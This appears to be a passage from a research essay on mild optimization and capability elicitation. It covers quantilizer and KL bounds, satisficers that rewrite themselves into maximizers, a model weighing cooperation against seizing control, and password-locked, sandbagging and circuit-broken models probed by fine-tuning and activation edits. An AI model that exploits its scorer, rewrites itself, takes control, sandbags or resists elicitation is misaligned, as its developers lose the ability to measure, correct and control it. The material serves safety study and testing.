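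The limit is much weaker if the output that earns partial credit was rare before training. This may be true of the Lua model that learned to print "0". If the untrained model wrote such a program once in 1,000 attempts, the limit would allow 1,000 times the untrained model's expected harm. Printing "0" does little harm, but the limit would be just as weak for an equally rare program that earned the same 0.2 by tampering with the scorer. The reward curve would look the same whether the output had been common or rare.

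Ordinary training doesn't enforce the cap, either. With K = 5, the cap allows an exploit that started at 1 per cent to reach at most 5 per cent. In the earlier two-output example, the exploit goes from 5 to 50 per cent in only about 60 units of time.

Applying the bound to a language model also requires deciding what counts as one output. If each token of a 200-token program has a probability of 0.9, the whole program has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. If the model settles on exactly that text, K is about 1.4 billion and the bound gives no protection. The sensible approach is to group similar outputs, such as all programs that print a fixed string, and use the probability of the group. This is valid if everything in the group is equally harmful, or if training keeps the proportions within the group the same. But the growth rule of Shang and colleagues implies that training changes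 those proportions, because among outputs with the same above-average reward, the more likely ones gain faster. If a group starts at 20 per cent but training concentrates on one version that started at 2 per cent, K is 50 instead of 5.

Some training methods do limit K. A common one subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The best policy under this penalty is

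π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.5 this factor is about 7.4, which is comparable to a quantilizer. With β = 0.1 it is about 22,000.

The penalty limits K because the best policy still chooses at random. *When to use quantilization* warns that agents that pick the action with the best weighted mix of reward and likelihood tend to settle on one action, whose hidden loss could be unlimited. A policy that has settled on one output carries much the same risk, although the damage can still be limited if that output had a high initial probability.

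Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. This is because the increases in probability multiply across steps. If an agent makes its choice at each of ten steps five times as likely as before, the whole sequence becomes 5¹⁰ times as likely, or nearly ten million times. If the harms of the steps add up, the expected harm still rises by at most a factor of 5. But ordinary steps can be harmful in combination, for example when an agent reads a password in one step and uses it in another. The same multiplication applies when developers start each round of training from the last round's policy. Three rounds with K = 5 allow up to 125 times the expected harm of the first model.

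### Whether the starting point was safe

A fivefold limit offers little protection if the initial policy was already harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, formalizes the condition that it isn't. The designer's true objective is U + I, where U is the stated reward and I is everything the designer cares about but left out. The agent also has demonstrations, whose average value of I is assumed to be at least −k. The assumption is that a teacher who forgets to mention a rule will still mostly follow it when demonstrating the task.

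If I is never positive, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q on average through the omissions, while imitating the demonstrations loses at most k. If k is 0.05 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer could lose up to 0.5 and the imitator up to 0.05, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the stated reward by more than 0.45. By the same calculation, a policy that climbed from 0.2 to a plateau at 0.6, with K = 10, would have a worse guarantee than the untrained model, though it might still do better in practice.

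The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. Suppose half of the initial policy's outputs do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, so the policy looks harmless on average. A quantilizer that happened to keep only the harmful half would do 100 units of harm, even though it made no output more than twice as likely as before. The bound on expected harm still holds, because the initial policy's expected harm was 50 without counting the good, and the quantilizer only doubled it. Carey shows that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. He thinks this model suits fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have large and complicated consequences.

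When hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the stated reward or imitating, depending on the numbers. A quantilizer's guarantee is worse than the better of those two, so mild optimization is not always the cautious choice.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a related conclusion about rewards that are sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking a cake. They prove that if the reward could be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent. Any protection therefore requires an assumption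 about where the reward is reliable.

They also find that quantilization may be more robust when states with high reward far outnumber corrupt ones. This suggests a use for partial credit. Suppose 900 honest outputs earn 0.8, while 5 honest outputs and 10 exploits earn 1. Choosing at random among the outputs that earn 1 gives an exploit two thirds of the time, but choosing at random among all those that earn at least 0.8 gives one only about 1 per cent of the time. Accepting partial solutions helps because so many of them are honest. A policy that always produces the same output loses this advantage.

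Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive out of a valley quickly, but the reward was for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the goal was to score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward counted only the score. For each task, the quantilizers imitated the higher-scoring part of a set of human games. The sets ranged from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts at Hopper.

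Agents trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it on all three tasks. The Hopper agent, for instance, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the real goal in every task. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theory gave them a guarantee only on Pinball. Carey points out that the quantilizers saw only samples from the trusted distribution and could only approximate the ideal quantilizer. These results support limiting optimization when the reward has a known flaw, but they don't show that going beyond imitation is usually worth the risk.

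### What limited optimization gives up

A simple way to get a similar guarantee from a language model is to sample n outputs from the initial policy and keep the one with the highest reward. The model can return an output only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's initial probability, so K is at most n.

The same limit applies to good outputs. If the initial policy writes full solutions with probability p, a q-quantilizer writes them with probability at most p/q. On the HAS plateau in Manufactoria, fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test, so a 0.01-quantilizer based on that policy would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. A developer would need to sample about 7,000 programs per puzzle for an even chance of finding a full solution, and sampling that many would make the safety limit almost meaningless. By the end of the staged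 training run, the model solved nearly every puzzle.

On HAS, limited optimization would sacrifice nearly all of the possible performance, because the behaviour the designer wants is very rare under the initial policy. Training has to move far from that policy to reach it, and the bound allows for the possibility that anything so unusual is also harmful. Less performance is lost when the model already succeeds sometimes. If it writes a full solution once in ten attempts and the reward ranks full solutions above everything else, a 0.1-quantilizer writes one every time, and its expected harm is at most ten times the initial policy's.

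Taylor suggested a compromise in which the quantilizer has a low impact only in a restricted domain and can get more of the benefits of maximization elsewhere. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### A satisficer that rewrites itself

A satisficer might also become a maximiser, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten.

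Now suppose the satisficer can rewrite its own code. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility U, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E(U if a maximizer pursues U) ≥ E(U if a satisficer pursues U).

A maximizer would reach any target that a satisficer would. When the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it can succeed more easily by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers rule out every version of this kind of self-rewriting.

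The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer would be good enough for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose to become one, since remaining as it is might also be good enough. When a commenter raised a similar objection, Armstrong replied that rewriting itself as a maximizer would meet the satisficer's target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by turning itself into a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses them. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the 9,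 so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

Other commenters suggested that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, including the decision to refuse the 9, so she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this as further support, since she would be acting as a maximizer anyway. But one commenter pointed out that such an agent still differs from a maximizer when several strategies reach the target, because it can choose among them in some other way.

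The other suggestion was to cap the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add none. Sally then expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to. The cap also prevents some strange gambles that Armstrong's satisficer could accept, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of 10. The capped agent would much rather make 9 paperclips. Armstrong answered that the capped agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. But the difference matters in practice, because although the capped agent has no use for a tenth paperclip, it may still go to great lengths to be certain of nine, as in the pink car example.

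Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but just as well of building a maximizer. It could also add more optimization in smaller ways, since taking the top-ranked option is often as easy as taking a random good one. Armstrong later said that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because in some situations, such as Sally's game, they would prefer to become maximizers.

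Quantilizers may resist this better. A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If people doing the task would build a maximizer in one case in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one in at most one case in 10,000. Arbital therefore argues that a quantilizer is less willing than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant are more doubtful, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

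These claims are compatible. The bound makes unusual ways of delegating unlikely, but it gives no protection where delegating to an optimizer is normal. Software engineers often write programs that search for the best answer, so a distribution based on their work would contain many maximizers.

A policy that writes Manufactoria programs cannot rewrite itself, so Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to it directly. The argument becomes more relevant when a model helps train its successor. Even if such a model had learned to accept modest results, it would need some further reason to pass that tendency on.

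### Aiming for a range

Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a satisficer with an upper limit on its expected utility as well as a lower one. Such an agent would not normally turn into a maximizer, because a maximizer might exceed the upper limit.

*Agents that don't become maximisers*, which he posted the next day, gives an example of how differently such an agent can behave. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. Suppose it chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, so no maximizer could have them, but they give an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. Choosing at random also gives an average of 5. If the agent doesn't choose at random, every consistent ranking of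 the three actions gives an average outside the range.

An ordinary satisficer sets only a lower limit on expected utility, while a doubly bounded one also sets an upper limit, so it can reject a plan for having too much. But Armstrong concedes that the agent could still combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. If the range is 0.8 to 1, it can use a plan that gives a utility of 1 with 90 per cent probability and 0 otherwise, however extreme the plan is. It might also avoid information that would move its estimate out of the range. In the comments, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and says that it would usually rewrite itself into something else very quickly. He considers it an interesting example rather than a directly useful design.

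Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed a related approach in a project called SatisfIA. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes their search for an alternative to powerful agents that maximize an objective. In the simplest version, the goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If one action gives 4 on average and another gives 12, an agent with a target of 6 can take the second a quarter of the time and the first otherwise.

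Such a target would change how a plateau works. Suppose training minimized (V − τ)², where V is the average reward and τ is the target. In the growth rule, this multiplies each logit's growth rate by 2(τ − V). Training stops when V reaches τ, and lowers V if it goes above τ. Once a policy reached a target of 0.6, training would therefore not push it towards an exploit with a higher reward, whereas training on an ordinary plateau would.

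Armstrong's objection still applies, because a target for average reward limits how much reward a policy gets without controlling how it gets it. A policy can meet a target of 0.6 by doing honest partial work worth 0.6, or by using an exploit to get a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of its attempts and failing on the rest. To rule out the exploit, designers would need further criteria for choosing among the ways to reach the target.

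### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Developers might also try to give a model preferences that are easy to satisfy. The model could then satisfy them by cooperating, and would gain little by resisting its developers. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post made a similar suggestion, that a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests that people are likely to grant, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail.

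Preferences like these can make cooperation the better choice for a model. Suppose a model values getting what it wants at 1 and not getting it at 0. Cooperation gets the model what it wants with probability s, and an attempt to take control does so with probability p. The model does better by cooperating whenever s is greater than p, so it cooperates if s = 0.9 and p = 0.3. If its preferences instead had no upper limit, and control would bring it 1,000 times as much as cooperation, the attempt would be worth 300 and cooperation only 0.9.

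In the pink car example, a more capable model that could take control with a probability of 0.99 would do better by taking control, even though its preference is easy to satisfy and its developers are very likely to satisfy it. It would be protecting its supply rather than seeking more. The argument therefore relies on developers keeping their promises and on the model having little chance of success if it turns against them. The developers also have to know what the model wants. Satisfying one preference offers little security if the model has another that they haven't noticed and can't satisfy. And a model that gets what it wants regardless of how well it works may have less reason to work well.

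We can't infer any of this from a plateau. A policy can earn 0.6 because its training almost never samples anything better, because better outputs have too little probability to grow, or, at least in principle, because it has learned a preference that 0.6 fully satisfies. The reward curve is equally flat in all three cases. The growth rule explains the first two without assuming any such preference.

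## Testing whether a plateau hides capability

AI developers judge how dangerous a model is partly by what it fails to do. If testers try hard to get a model to carry out a cyberattack and it never succeeds, the company may release it with lighter safeguards. Prompting alone often fails to reveal what a model can do, so leading companies now also train models on dangerous tasks with reinforcement learning before release, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out. This training can end on a partial-credit plateau, and testers who mistake that plateau for the model's ceiling will underestimate the danger.

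Whether a model counts as having an ability depends partly on who might use it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the skill. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. This definition covers what people could get from a model through a company's ordinary service. It leaves out what they could get by training the model, which matters if the company publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning. The Manufactoria model would have looked incapable by this definition while on its plateau, although a different reward later got it to solve every test puzzle.

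### Drawing more samples

The simplest test is to sample many outputs and look for a full solution. If each output succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts include at least one success 63 per cent of the time.

If the checker is sound, one full solution proves that the policy can produce it, while failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. After n failures and no successes, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/n, so 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of 2.3 per cent, and 1,024 failures with 0.3 per cent. Someone who can check answers easily could still exploit a rate that low. The test also needs tasks that a model can't solve by luck, because sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

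Comparing pass@1 with pass@k shows whether failures are scattered or concentrated on particular tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both for SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have solved 96 per cent, so it must have had little chance on many of the tasks it failed. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent, so extra attempts removed nearly all of its failures.

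When training plateaus, testers should sample from the initial policy as well as the trained one, because training can make full solutions rarer. If the initial policy produces more full solutions in the same large number of attempts, training has hidden some of the model's ability. If neither produces any, the model might still learn to with further training.

### Changing the reward

Testers can also switch one run to binary reward, as on Manufactoria, and continue a second run with the old reward for the same number of steps. If only the first run improves, partial credit was probably limiting the policy. If both improve, the plateau was temporary under either reward.

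If neither improves, both may have missed the same ability. The same could be true of the two runs on ordinary programming problems that agreed 97 per cent of the time. To find out whether reinforcement learning misses abilities this way, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by fine-tuning a language model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. Without the password, the model looked weak but still had the ability. They then tried to recover that ability without the password.

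In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good programs when given the password and imitated Pythia-1B, a small and much weaker model, without it. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked very well. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorize. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. The main exception was explaining mistakes in code, where fine-tuning never brought the model up to its performance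 with the password.

The demonstrations had to be good to unlock the model fully. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B itself but often far worse than it did with the password. Adding more Llama-7B demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens safety tests that fine-tune a new model on an older model's answers, as Anthropic had done with Claude 3. The problem would be worse for a model that is better than any available human expert, since nobody could write demonstrations at its level.

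They also tried reinforcement learning with binary reward. In one method, expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, repeating this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability on coding and on explaining mistakes, but only if the model was already right often enough without the password. It did worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B rarely succeeds. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens without the password. Continuous rewards made training somewhat faster but had little effect on the overall results.

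The random-token model is the clearest evidence that a model can have an ability even when its reward curve is flat. It could do the task whenever it received the password, but reinforcement learning could not elicit this ability because none of the sampled attempts succeeded.

### Teaching an ability or revealing one

Fine-tuning an ordinary model raises the same question as the Manufactoria result: did training create the ability or uncover it?

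The number of examples helps separate the two explanations. Four worked examples can't teach a model to program, so if they produce a large gain on many different problems, the model could almost certainly program already. With 100,000 examples, this argument fails. Testers could also fine-tune a comparable model that lacks the ability. If that model gains just as much from the same examples, they are probably teaching the ability. Small gains are still hard to interpret. For example, when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's own answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

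If the worry is that someone will steal the weights, it matters less whether 100 examples teach the model an ability or reveal one it already had, because the ability is nearly as dangerous either way. But the distinction matters a lot for a model that people can only prompt, and for predicting whether the model might use the ability unprompted.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to recover than the ones they locked behind a password. A password is a simple trigger, while a real model's behaviour may depend on its context in much more complicated ways. Their locked models also imitated weak models that sometimes succeeded, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. Most of the strong models had been trained for the specific task, which may have made the hidden behaviour easier to recover by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment,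 models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning.

The model's own behaviour can also cause a plateau. *Exploration Hacking* reports that a model can be made to resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out its abilities.

### Editing activations

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A plateau can form without it, but methods for exposing sandbagging could also help test whether a plateau hides capability, especially methods that don't risk teaching the model the capability they are meant to detect.

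One such method changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested it on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They found a direction v much as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had, from the difference between average activations, here with and without the password on about 40 questions, and scaled it to length one. They then replaced each activation h at up to five layers with

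h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where t* is the average position along v when the model has the password. The first two terms remove the activation's current position along v, and the last puts it where it would be if the password were present.

The edit recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between accuracy with and without the password, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent. Figures above 100 mean that the model did slightly better than with the password. A random direction recovered nothing. The edit writes the same number for every question, so it can't supply the answers, which must already have been available to the model.

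The edit has to set the position along v correctly. In the smallest model, the position was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61 per cent of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common alternative, moved it only 29 per cent of the way and recovered about a third of the gap on average. This may be why Hofstätter and colleagues found in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that adding a vector to the activations did not work.

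In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to answer questions wrongly. They then looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) whose activity no longer varied with that of their usual group. Switching off the heads that had changed most raised a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MMLU from 24 to 53 per cent, while switching off random heads left it at about 22 per cent. Across the four models, accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. Since removing components can't add knowledge, the Mistral model's gain is good evidence that it already had the knowledge.

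Neither method transfers easily to a plateau. Le and colleagues' method requires examples of the model performing well, and a policy on a plateau may have none. A direction they fitted to one set of questions worked on others, but a direction from a model instructed to fail recovered almost none of the lost performance in a model fine-tuned to fail. A direction from a password-locked model might therefore be useless on a plateau. There may also be no switch to find. So although a successful edit would be strong evidence of hidden ability, a failed one would be only weak evidence against it.

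Editing also worked less well on longer answers. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt looked like an evaluation. The edit recovered 95 to 101 per cent of the gap when the answer was a single letter, but in three of four runs where the model wrote its answer freely, no edit restored the ability without damaging the text.

### Two papers that disagree about fine-tuning

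Both papers also tested fine-tuning on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which have had further training to disrupt their internal representations when the password is missing. They came to nearly opposite results:

| Fine-tuning results | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, share of the gap recovered | 90–103% | 19% or less |
| Niyigaba and colleagues, accuracy of Mistral base model | 28–39% | 55–58% |
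| Niyigaba and colleagues, accuracy of Mistral instruct model | 18–21% | 29–34% |

The rows use different units, so a model can recover the whole gap and still have only moderate accuracy. But the difference in units can't explain the poor results on the locked Mistral models. Five solved examples in the prompt got them to 58 and 51 per cent, far above what fine-tuning achieved, so the models had much more ability than fine-tuning brought out.

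The number of demonstrations might explain part of it. In their main experiments on models instructed to fail, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations. With sixteen, Qwen3-32B's average MMLU accuracy rose from 64 to 74 per cent, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 19 points to 2. If the locked models also received very few demonstrations, their poor recovery would fit Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions can need hundreds. The locks also differed. Niyigaba and colleagues used models from *The Elicitation Game*, while Le and colleagues fine-tuned models they had locked themselves.

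The scoring method or the strength of the circuit-breaking might explain why fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models, but a shortage of demonstrations can't. When Le and colleagues edited a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* and scored only which answer letter it chose, they seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap. But the model's text was often incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35 per cent.

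No single method was best on every model. On the circuit-broken base model, starting the answer with a phrase that committed it to being correct gave 61 per cent, whereas five examples in the prompt gave 27. The best result from several methods is a lower bound on the model's ability, so one failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a plateau is a ceiling.

### One benchmark, two apparent ceilings

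The choice of score can also change a model's apparent ceiling, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, shows by how much. It contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The binary score is the share of tasks the model completes in full, and the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints it meets.

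| Model | Tasks | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | All 108 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | All 108 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | All 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 offline | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 offline | 34.7% | 70.2% |
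| GPT-6 Astra | 82 offline | Not given | 72.6% |

The binary scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which copied most of its comparison figures from other reports. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for its larger model, which scored 21.2 per cent on the binary measure and 53.3 per cent on the partial-credit measure.

Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6 per cent is a binary score and GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 per cent is a partial one, so the apparent gain of 52 points comes mostly from the difference in scoring method. Their partial scores differ by about 18 points, and even those come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI published only the partial score for Astra. A system that Zhu and colleagues built from open models had nearly the same partial score, 72.0 per cent, and completed 37.8 per cent of the tasks.

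A model's binary score can also rise while its partial score stays on a plateau. When Claude Opus 4.7 could take several actions per step, its partial score stayed at 49 per cent, but its binary score rose from 13.9 to 18.2. The rise is only about five tasks, so some of it may be chance. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 with several actions per step, but completed fewer tasks.

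An average partial score is also a poor guide to performance on any one task. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 20.6 of its 54.8 points from tasks it completed, so it averaged about 43 per cent on the others. If it had a 54.8 per cent chance of meeting each checkpoint, independently of the rest, it would complete a 27-checkpoint task less than once in ten million attempts. Its successes were concentrated in particular tasks, so testers need the results for each task as well as the average.

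*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computing raises partial credit rather than the number of completed tasks, but the figures support this only weakly. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5.3 points higher on the partial measure, but 7.6 points higher on the binary one. These are also different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing. The evidence on task length is clearer. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high.

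The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments when standard software let it carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost, when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. A tester who had used only the standard software could have mistaken 62.7 per cent for the model's ceiling.

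### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

An older dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or whether binary scores make gradual progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it.

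Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in scores are often created by the choice of metric. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the exact-match score goes from 0.6 to 11 and then 60 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a plateau near zero followed by a jump. On arithmetic problems, they found that the jump largely disappeared when they gave credit for nearly correct answers.

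Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scores can hide gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) supported this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics, so smoother scores remove only some of the jumps.

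A flat rate of full solutions during training can also hide steady progress that partial credit would show. But on Manufactoria the partial-credit pass rate had levelled off too, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain that plateau.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning models on a task made the jump in performance occur in less capable models. A model that scores at chance when prompted may therefore need only a little training to do the task, though the jump alone doesn't show whether that training reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one.
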